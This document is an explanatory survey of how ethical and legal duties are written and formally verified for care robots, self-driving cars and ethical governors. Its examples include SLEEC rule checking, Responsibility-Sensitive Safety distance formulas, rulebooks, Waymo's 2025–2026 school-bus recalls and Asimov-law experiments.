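The run has five tocks between the fall and the call, and the rule allows four. The robot spent three minutes on the ingredients and two more on whatever it had to do before calling. If it had dropped the ingredients at once and the rest had still taken two minutes, it would have called within the limit. R3′ has the same four-minute limit for a person who assents, so this design would break it too.

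Getir Yaman and colleagues found similar problems in their own designs. One rule required their dressing robot to call support within one minute of a fall if the user assented. But if the user had also just abandoned a dressing session, another rule gave the robot two minutes to agree on a second attempt before it called anyone, so the two rules conflicted. A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, so they relaxed it, though that is not obviously the right decision for someone who has fallen.

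Verification also covered only a small part of the rules. After the experts had removed the faults, the drone had nine rules and the dressing robot had 16, but only two of the drone's rules and five of the dressing robot's concerned capabilities that the modelled designs had. Each design broke one of the rules it was checked against. Much of the gap in coverage arose because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities. Still, "verified against its ethical rules" means little unless the developers also state how many of the rules they checked.

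### Fuzzy logic and state machines

SLEEC measures such as userResponsive are either true or false, but a person can be partly dressed or slightly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a robot opens the curtains on request if the user is dressed. If the user is undressed, it opens them only if the user is highly distressed.

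The user gives each type of clothing a score and sets a threshold, such as 0.8. A shirt at 0.4 and trousers at 0.5 add up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. A sock and a hat come to only 0.23. For distress, the robot compares the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature with a set of rules. Each rule *i* gives a distress level Dᵢ, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high, and a weight wᵢ that depends on how well the readings fit the rule. The result is a weighted average:

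D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

In the example D* is 0.635. The threshold for "highly distressed" is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the user is undressed.

The precision is somewhat misleading. If only medium and high distress contribute, the formula gives 0.635 when medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%, yet Assadi and Inverardi describe 0.635 as closer to high. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which distress outweighs privacy, and 0.6, where high has only a third of the weight, seems low. The SLEEC language can already handle degrees. Under one of its rules, the dressing robot opens the curtains if the user's distress is above "medium" on a scale. Fuzzy logic mainly offers a way to calculate where the user is on that scale, and Assadi and Inverardi do not show how to check fuzzy rules for conflicts.

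They also replace "unless" with "if", "then" and "else", because logicians interpret "unless" in more than one way. This concern is justified, as another 2026 approach shows. De Sanctis and colleagues encode their rules as abstract state machines, which are programs made of conditional updates that engineers can both analyse and run. With a trigger C₀, two defeating conditions C₁ and C₂, and responses O₀, O₁ and O₂, their encoding is:

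- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

Here C₂ has an effect only if C₁ is also true. In the SLEEC language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last defeater whose condition is true takes precedence, even if the earlier conditions are false.

The difference matters for one of the rehabilitation robot's own rules. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. The rule has three defeaters, in this order:

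1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and is in pain. In the state-machine version, the first condition is false, so the robot shows the next exercise. Under the other reading, it would alert a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they say another part of the robot's software should deal with severe problems. But an expert who reviewed only the English wording could easily approve the rule while expecting the robot to alert a nurse.

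State machines let engineers specify directly that the robot must never be required to open and close a door at the same time, and have a tool look for violations. Engineers can also run the checked model inside the robot. In 750 tests of the rehabilitation robot's nine rules, the robot's behaviour always matched what they required. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but the tests did not check whether the rules themselves were right.

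*Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with checks for conflicts and redundancies and an "unless–until" clause that temporarily suspends a rule. Such a clause might suit R3, since a smoke alarm could then end the bar on calling. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to implement SLEEC rules, using a style of programming in which a program's behaviour changes with its context.

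| Approach | Faults it finds in rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| tock-CSP with FDR | Conflict and redundancy, in pairs of rules | Two case studies with 38 rules in total |
| LEGOS | All four faults, across the whole set | Nine case studies with 233 rules |
| Fuzzy logic | None shown | One worked example |
| Abstract state machines | Conflict and redundancy | 750 tests of behaviour under nine rules |

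The two SLEEC checkers currently have the best supporting evidence for use in safety-critical robots. A team could also combine approaches by checking its rules with LEGOS, calculating distress with fuzzy logic and running the result as a state machine, but it would first have to decide what "unless" means.

### Can a finite set of rules be enough?

Calinescu and colleagues themselves quote Alan Turing's 1950 objection that nobody can write a set of rules covering what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. The same presumably applies to robots. Each defeater deals with one exception, and there may always be another. R3 needed an exception for people who refuse help, then one for people who cannot answer, and it still has none for people who refuse and then pass out.

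A rule set for one robot is easier to write than a complete code of ethics. ALMI can do only a limited number of things, so a team can ask what could be wrong with using each capability. A single rule can also cover endlessly many situations. R2, for example, applies to every smoke alarm, whatever caused it. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect that a typical machine will need tens of rules, not hundreds. But Calinescu and colleagues accept that nobody has a formal criterion for when a set is sufficient, and they list this as an open problem.

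Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a positive outcome if the people involved cannot agree on the rules, if the rules demand a capability that is impossible or too expensive, or if ethical objections remove so many of the robot's capabilities that it is no longer useful. They reason that cancelling prevents the release of a machine that could violate norms and may show where better technology or regulation is needed. For example, if no affordable sensor could tell an unconscious person from one who refuses help, the developers should not sell ALMI as a robot that responds to falls.

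This principle is sound, and many development processes lack it, but it deals only with gaps the team has found. A team that never thinks of the person who passes out later will complete all five stages, and every check will succeed. Cancellation also depends on someone willing to give up the money already spent, so the decision is safer with an independent reviewer than with the project's own managers.

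The remaining gaps matter less if the machine has a safe response for situations that no rule covers. SLEEC rules permit anything they do not forbid, so the designers have to add such a response themselves. ALMI, for example, could stop what it is doing and contact a carer. That would have helped the person who passed out, if the robot had noticed something was wrong.

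## How are a self-driving car's duties written and tested?

When no rule covers a situation, a care robot can usually stop and call someone. Stopping is much riskier for a car on a motorway, so a car's duties also have to cover how it keeps moving among other drivers. Researchers have written these duties as distance formulas, statements in a logic of obligation, traffic laws in temporal logic, and ranked lists of rules. Some of these methods could probably have caught a fault in 2025 that made Waymo's robotaxis drive past stopped school buses.

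### A formula for following distance

Drivers have a legal duty of care, which means they must take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned one interpretation of this duty into mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company owned by Intel, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules:

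- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way, but wait for others to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they imagine a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The distance between them is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

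d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ (rho) | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car accelerates while responding | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | The least the rear car brakes after responding | 4 m/s² |
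| b_max | The most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In half a second the rear car travels 10 m at its original speed, plus 0.375 m because it is accelerating.
2. It is now moving at 21.5 m/s, and needs 21.5² / 8 ≈ 57.8 m to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m.
4. The safe distance is 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 m.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car covers this distance in about 2.2 seconds. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that an engineer had found in the original derivation.

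RSS also specifies a proper response when the gap becomes unsafe. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions uses induction over time. The cars can collide only after the gap has become unsafe. Just before it became unsafe, the gap was safe, so by definition the rear car will stop in time if it responds properly. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument covers the next time it becomes unsafe.

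### What the proof assumes

A car that responds properly is guaranteed not to hit the car in front if the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. The rear car must also measure speeds and distances correctly and respond within the stated time, and its brakes and the road surface must allow it to slow at a rate of at least b_min.

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m instead of 25. The gap is then 5 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the front car at about 23 km/h.

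The formula also assumes, less obviously, that b_min is smaller than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this assumption in their proof, but also suggest setting b_min higher for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. If b_min exceeded b_max, the formula could give too short a distance. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s responds instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of about 6 m, but the gap shrinks by 12.5 m before the cars' speeds match, so they would crash. Engineers would need to derive a different formula for this case.

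*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The researchers then translated the verified model into Python while preserving the safety proof, and tested the code in simulation. This narrows the usual gap between a model and the program that runs, but the proof covers only motion along the lane.

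Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cover lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. They prove that no collisions would occur if every road user complied with the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to cars with human drivers, and its guarantee depends on the same condition. Not everyone will comply, so the result about a single careful car is more useful for now.

RSS restricts what a car may do without specifying how the car chooses its actions, so designers can also use RSS to limit a neural network that drives the car.

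### Who chooses the numbers?

The most common worry about RSS is that its guarantees depend on numbers somebody has to choose. Changing one value in the example has a large effect:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 23.9 m |
| Front car brakes by up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m |
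| No limit on the front car's braking | 68.2 m |

A maker that wants its cars to keep up in dense traffic has a reason to choose values that allow shorter gaps. Its cars could follow at little more than half the original distance with the third row's values, and the proof would still be valid.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the numbers involve a compromise. Without an assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake, a self-driving car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. They also rightly point out that every driver makes such assumptions, and that a formula at least opens the assumptions to criticism. For now, though, the new UN rules let the manufacturer choose the values, within the competent and careful driver standard.

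### Who is to blame?

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they did not respond properly. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is true only if the model's assumptions hold and "cause" means failing to respond properly. A maker could propose this definition of "cause" for the UN collision requirement, but a regulator does not have to accept it.

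One of the pedestrian examples shows why a regulator might hesitate over RSS. A car approaches a crossing on a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. Under RSS, the car may keep to its normal speed and is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when it is too close to stop. Many careful drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child. A regulator could give children priority in the model, as RSS already does for pedestrians on residential streets, but traffic would then move more slowly.

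Sometimes nobody in the collision is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car cannot stop and hits the stationary vehicle. RSS allowed the following car to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car ahead was not, but it wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that such a crash cannot happen if everyone complies. This is correct, but the person in the stationary vehicle still needs someone to pay for the damage.

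### What a car ought to do

Mobileye writes its five rules in ordinary English and its distances in equations, so people cannot easily work out what the rules imply together. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) translated some of the rules into deontic logic, which deals with obligation, permission and prohibition.

Ordinary temporal logic is unsuitable for writing a car's duties. In that logic, G p ("p is always true") implies that p is true now. But "p is obligatory" must not imply that p is true, because a car that ought to stop may fail to do so. The logic also has to distinguish what a car will do, what it can do, what it ensures and what it ought to ensure. A car that slides into the next lane on ice changes lanes, but it does not ensure the lane change in this sense.

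Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a version of deontic logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. It calculates a car's obligations at a given moment in four steps:

1. List the actions open to the car, and the futures that could follow each one, depending on what others do.
2. Give each future a value.
3. Discard any action if another one is better whatever the other drivers do.
4. The car ought to ensure A if A is true in every possible future of every remaining action.

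The car has permission to ensure A if it has no obligation to ensure the opposite.

In an invented example, a car is about to merge and another car is coming:

| Action | Value if the other car gives way | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6 | 6 |
| Do not yield | 8 | 0 (collision) |

Neither action is better in both columns, so both remain. Since one of them can lead to a collision, the car has no obligation to avoid colliding. If the designers raise the value of yielding from 6 to 9, yielding is better in both columns, so only yielding remains and the car now has that obligation. The obligations therefore depend on the values designers assign to outcomes, much as RSS depends on its parameters.

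### Problems found in the RSS rules

Translating the rules into logic exposed faults that are easy to miss in English. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the right-of-way rule as a duty on each car to ensure that it does not take the right of way. If a car is sliding into a junction on a wet road and cannot avoid going through, its duty in the logic is to make every other driver give way, which it has no power to do. They rewrote the rule so that a car must not proceed unless it has been given the right of way. They also added a duty on the whole group to give some car the right of way, since otherwise all the cars could wait forever. They left out the rules on limited visibility and avoiding accidents, which they found too vague to formalise.

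Their most serious criticism concerns accidents between other people. Under RSS, a car checks its distance from each vehicle separately and is not responsible for what two others do to each other. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason could make the driver behind brake too, and a third driver could then hit the second. In this logic, choosing not to refrain from something amounts to doing it. They conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate other people's accidents.

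Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check vehicles in pairs because their proof depends on a car never having contradictory duties. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS forbids a front car to brake harder than b_max once the gap behind it is unsafe, but it still allows gentler braking for no reason. A separate rule against needless braking would probably answer much of the criticism without changing the pairwise checks.

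Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a model checker for obligations and tried it on a published controller for merging onto and leaving a highway. In the first version, the car had no obligation to avoid collisions whenever it was on or entering the road, because a reckless driver could always hit it. They then modelled the other car's behaviour and gave a high value to yielding. At the merging point, the car was now obliged not to collide in the next step. When they changed the values so that not yielding was also among the best actions, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively.

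In another test they treated the car as an ambulance. Values that favoured courteous driving took away its permission to leave the highway early.

The model checker establishes whether a car has an obligation, but not whether the car meets it. A car could have a duty to yield and still fail to yield because of a programming error. Engineers would need ordinary model checking to check whether the car does yield. The highway controller is also far simpler than a real robotaxi's software.

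### Crossing a solid line

Traffic law often has exceptions, and an exception has to appear in the formula. Suppose that a van has broken down in a car's lane, beside a solid line. The law in this example allows drivers to cross the line only to pass an obstruction, and only when the oncoming lane is clear. A first attempt in temporal logic might be:

G (crossing → (obstructed ∧ clear))

This formula applies at every moment of the manoeuvre. If an oncoming car appears when the automated car is halfway past the van, "clear" becomes false and the car has broken the rule, whatever it does next. A better version checks the conditions when the car starts to cross and gives it a deadline to return:

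- G (start-crossing → (obstructed ∧ enough-gap))
- G (start-crossing → F≤10 back-in-lane)

Here F≤10 means "within 10 seconds". Someone still has to define "obstructed". If the definition includes any stationary vehicle, the formula lets the car overtake a queue at a red light.

Engineers can give such formulas to a model checker or to a monitor in the car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite an earlier project that encoded RSS for monitoring in Signal Temporal Logic, which is designed for measured quantities such as speed and distance.

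These formulas separate lawful from unlawful behaviour but do not help the car choose when every option breaks some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose a method for making this choice in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and they used it on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. When the rules form a single ranking, the car compares outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

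In an invented rulebook for the broken-down van, the columns run from highest priority to lowest:

| Option | Collision | Shortfall in distance to oncoming traffic | Time stuck beyond 30 s | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van for 10 minutes | None | 0 m | 570 s | 0 s |
| Pull out now | None | 20 m | 0 s | 6 s |
| Wait 40 s for a gap, then pass | None | 0 m | 10 s | 6 s |
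| Wait 40 s, pass and return late | None | 0 m | 10 s | 9 s |

No option causes a collision. The car rejects pulling out now because it is the worst option for distance. It then rejects staying behind the van, which does worse on the third rule, and returning late, which does worse on the fourth. The car therefore waits for a gap, passes the van and returns promptly.

If the designers swapped the last two rules, the car would stay behind the van. If they removed the 30-second allowance for delay, the car might cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist a moment sooner. Under a strict ranking, the size of a violation also doesn't affect which rule takes priority, so falling one centimetre short of the safe distance would count as worse than any delay. Designers can reduce this problem by allowing small violations, but they must then justify the size of each allowance.

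Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* has a similar priority. A car may break rules about lane lines to avoid a crash, as long as it does not cause another.

### The robotaxis that passed school buses

Waymo's cars had problems in 2025 because their software gave two duties the wrong priority. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, a Waymo car with nobody inside to supervise it stopped in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

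Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A car stopped for a bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others would do.

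Waymo knew of 12 citations for its cars passing stopped school buses, and of no collisions. Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases. By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

Model checking could probably have found this fault before release. The property is that if a car has stopped for a bus whose signals are on, it is still stopped at the next step:

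G ((stopped ∧ bus-signals) → X stopped)

Here X means "at the next step". A model of the car's decision rules would give a counterexample like this:

1. A school bus stops with its lights flashing, and the car stops.
2. The prediction software reports that the car is in the bus's way.
3. The car drives on while the lights are still flashing.

The checker finds this run only if the model allows every possible report, as in the aircraft studies. Engineers who assumed that the prediction software would never report a stationary bus as blocked would have missed the fault. Without that assumption, and with an accurate model of Waymo's decision software, they might have found it before the August release, since the feature was already in the software.

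The other methods would have helped to different degrees:

| Method | Could it have caught the 2025 fault? |
|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Probably not, since a car can pass a bus illegally while keeping a safe distance from everyone |
| Deontic logic | Yes, if engineers checked for an obligation to stay stopped and the values matched the car's real priorities |
| Rulebook | Yes, if engineers ranked staying stopped for a bus above keeping out of its way |
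| Conflict checkers for normative rules | Yes, if both duties were among the rules |

None of these methods would have caught the failure in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than many drivers there, but a competent and careful driver would have remained stopped.

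The car's decision followed correctly from a false belief, as it did for the search robot that missed a survivor under rubble. Engineers could add a rule that a remote answer may make the car more cautious but never less cautious. This rule would have kept the car stopped, but it could leave a car stranded whenever its cameras mistook something else for a school bus.

On 9 November 2026, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA was reviewing whether Waymo's 2025 update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Their causes are still under investigation. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about NHTSA's filing.

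Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The police rule has the same form as the school bus rule, so engineers could check both with one property: a car that has stopped for someone with the authority to stop it must wait until that person releases it.

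## How is a machine that weighs ethical principles verified?

A car that has stopped for a police officer has one correct response, which is to wait. In other situations, every option harms someone or something, so the machine has to compare the options. Engineers verify such a machine by checking its choice for every possible result of the comparisons. This can verify that the machine follows its ranking of principles, but validating the ranking takes separate checks. Researchers have so far tried these methods only on laboratory robots and software prototypes. In July 2025, Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use.

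### A robot that predicts harm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a consequence engine. This is a program that simulates the robot's possible next actions and estimates how dangerous each would be for the robot and for anyone nearby. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible actions. The engine scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

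| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

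In the experiments, the engine tested about 30 actions every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, or 10 seconds for each action. The hole was virtual. A second robot, which stood in for a human, could not detect the hole but turned away from obstacles.

With one proxy human, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its route, came close enough to make the proxy human turn away from the hole, and then continued to its own goal. The researchers then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in about 14 runs.

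In the run that the paper describes in detail, the engine gave neither proxy human priority, so the robot tried to save both and reached neither in time. In other runs it saved one, often because small differences in starting time or position had put that one in danger first. The engine also recalculated every half second, so the robot could change direction halfway through a rescue. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports the same behaviour in larger humanoid robots and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". In three of five trials, it set off towards one proxy human and then switched to the other.

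This wavering matters for verification because a robot could obey the rule at every step and still save nobody. If two people are in equal danger, it may go towards either, so it can keep alternating and reach neither in time. Engineers would have to check a property of the whole run, such as "if the robot can reach at least one person in time, it saves at least one". The robot had no rule for choosing between the two. A rule to keep the current target unless another becomes clearly better would probably have saved more people.

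### Checking the choice separately

Instead of using the simple rule above, the program on the wheeled robots gave each action a single score that combined progress towards the goal with danger to the robot and the proxy humans. It then picked the action with the best score. Such a program is hard to model check because the scores can take so many values. With badly chosen weights, it could also let faster progress outweigh somebody's safety.

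An ethical governor is a separate component that assesses a machine's possible actions and removes or reorders the unethical ones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the idea for military robots and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Engineers can verify a governor without verifying the rest of the robot, but a separate component may be easier to tamper with.

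Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a governor that the AJPF model checker could examine. The governor keeps the actions with the lowest total danger to people and, among those, the ones with the lowest danger to the robot. The robot then picks the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal.

The first model had a robot and two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that if a person was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

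The researchers also used PRISM to calculate how likely each person was to fall into the hole. One person never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of 0.71875. We can infer little about the real robots from these figures, because the modelled robot could cross the whole grid in one step and its first move always took it to the same far corner, with the hole between it and the second person.

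They then removed the grid and checked the governor alone. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes:

- the person falls into the hole
- the person is in a collision
- the robot falls into the hole
- the robot is in a collision.

This gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions together. AJPF searched them all and proved that the governor selects an action that would put the person in the hole only if every other action would too. It also proved that the governor selects an action that would put the robot in the hole only if every other action would put the robot or the person in the hole, or involve the person in a collision.

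The result for the robot also shows a weakness in the ranking, since the robot would drive into a hole to avoid bumping gently into someone. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for severe damage to the robot. The governor also looks only one action ahead, so it could choose a harmless-looking action that leaves only bad options.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

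A governor that only vetoes actions cannot rescue anyone unless the robot's ordinary program suggests a rescue. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a planner to the governor. If every ordinary task would leave a person in danger, the planner suggests three points where the robot could step into the person's path. The governor also logs its comparisons in an ethical black box.

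The experiments used Asimov's laws as the code of ethics because the laws are simple and well known. The choice was not a claim that real robots should follow them. One humanoid robot carried the governor and another acted as the proxy human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own program sent it to A | It went to B (Law 3, protect itself) |
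| The proxy human ordered it to A | It went to A (Law 2 over Law 3) |
| The proxy human walked towards A | It stepped in, then went to its own goal, B (Law 1 over Law 3) |
| The proxy human ordered it to A, then walked towards A | It stepped in, then went to A (Law 1 over Laws 2 and 3) |

The behaviour matched the laws each time, but the conditions were easy. The robot walked about twice as fast as the proxy human, and a camera system tracked everything in the arena. The paper reports only one trial, described as representative, for each situation.

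Like a rulebook, this governor compares two tasks on the highest law first and moves down only after a tie. It does not add up scores. Two different tasks tie on Law 1 if, for example, both leave the person more than 1.5 metres from danger. These thresholds affect which duty prevails, as the allowances for small violations do in a rulebook. If designers set a high threshold for danger to the robot, it will protect itself more readily.

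When options tie on every law, a separate rule decides between them. If the person is far from danger, the robot chooses the meeting point where it would wait longest, which leaves more room for errors in its predictions. If the person is close to danger, it chooses the shortest walk, because it could fall while walking. In a fifth experiment, the waiting rule led the robot to stop the proxy human much closer to the danger than before, but the robot arrived directly on the proxy human's path instead of approaching from the side.

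### Counting the cases

Each law gives a pair of tasks one of three verdicts: task *t* is better, task *u* is better, or they tie. Three laws therefore give at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations:

| What decides between *t* and *u* | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Law 1 | 18 |
| Law 2, after a tie on Law 1 | 6 |
| Law 3, after ties on Laws 1 and 2 | 2 |
| The rules on waiting and walking, after three ties | 1 |

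The researchers wanted to prove that the robot does worse on a lower law only for the sake of a higher one. For Law 3, the property is:

G ((*t* chosen ∧ *u* better on Law 3) → (*t* better on Law 1 ∨ *t* better on Law 2))

With two tasks, this property is easy to check by hand. There are only four combinations in which *u* is better on Law 3 but the robot chooses *t*. In three of them, *t* is better on Law 1. In the fourth, the tasks tie on Law 1 and *t* is better on Law 2. The property therefore holds. It only compares the tasks, so the robot may still choose one that leaves someone in danger if the alternatives are worse.

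AJPF ran the equivalent check on a model that the researchers' software generated automatically from the robot's Python code. The model also included the rules on waiting and walking, and whether the person was close to danger.

| Tasks available | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Adding one task made the check more than 5,000 times slower. Three tasks form three pairs, so the laws alone give 27³ = 19,683 combinations of verdicts. The researchers stopped the first attempt with three tasks when it had not finished after a week.

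Many of those combinations are impossible. If task 1 is safer for the person than task 2, and task 2 is safer than task 3, then task 1 must be safer than task 3. The researchers added this assumption, called transitivity, to the model, which leaves 19 of the 27 patterns of verdicts for each law and 19³ = 6,859 combinations for all three laws.

Proving that the robot eventually chooses a task also required assuming transitivity. Without that assumption, AJPF soon found a counterexample in which the robot chose nothing, because the governor chooses only a task that beats every other task, and no such task exists when the verdicts are circular. Like the corridor robot that never left its starting place, this robot would still satisfy the three properties about the laws. Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the real comparisons are transitive, and suggest that a monitor could check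 the model's assumptions while the robot operates.

The paper considers three tasks sufficient because the planner suggests three. However, in the rescue experiments the robot compared five tasks (the three meeting points and objects A and B). Model checking five tasks looks impractical, but a short mathematical argument covers any number. The governor chooses a task only if it beats every other task in a pairwise comparison, and the property holds for every pair. The argument applies to the rule as written, while AJPF checked a model of the actual program, so it would make sense to use both.

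Neither method checks the code that measures distances and compares them with the thresholds, because AJPF takes the verdicts as inputs. If a programming error reversed the verdict on human safety, the governor would pass every check but still choose the more dangerous task. Ordinary tests of the distance code should find such an error.

### Where should the aircraft land?

Some designers rank principles instead of laws. An ethical policy is a set of principles with a ranking that says how bad it is to break each one. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built such a policy into the agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. From most to least important, the principles were:

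1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft.
4. Do not damage property.

The agent normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air, which the researchers assume are ethical. It uses the policy only if no such plan is available or the plan it tried has failed. It then gets new options from a planner, which labels each one with the principles that option might break.

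In the emergency landing, the aircraft is low on fuel. The broad principles do not settle every choice, because the road and the field with power lines both put property at risk. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), uses more detailed concerns. Each has a rank, and a higher number means that breaking it is worse:

| Landing site | Broad principle at risk | Detailed concerns and their ranks |
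|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | None |
| Empty public road | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People | Collision with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent compares the worst concern at each site. The road and the power lines tie at 4, so it looks at the next worst, which is 2 for the road and 3 for the power lines. The road is therefore the better choice. As sites become unavailable, the choice changes as follows:

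| Sites available | Choice |
|---|---|
| All four | Empty field |
| Road, power lines, people | Road |
| Power lines, people | Field with power lines |
| People only | Field with people |

Four sites can form 15 sets of options. Under this ranking, the aircraft chooses the empty field in eight of them, the road in four, the field with power lines in two and the field with people in one. Dennis and Fisher describe using model checking to try every set and confirm that the aircraft chose the site they wanted each time.

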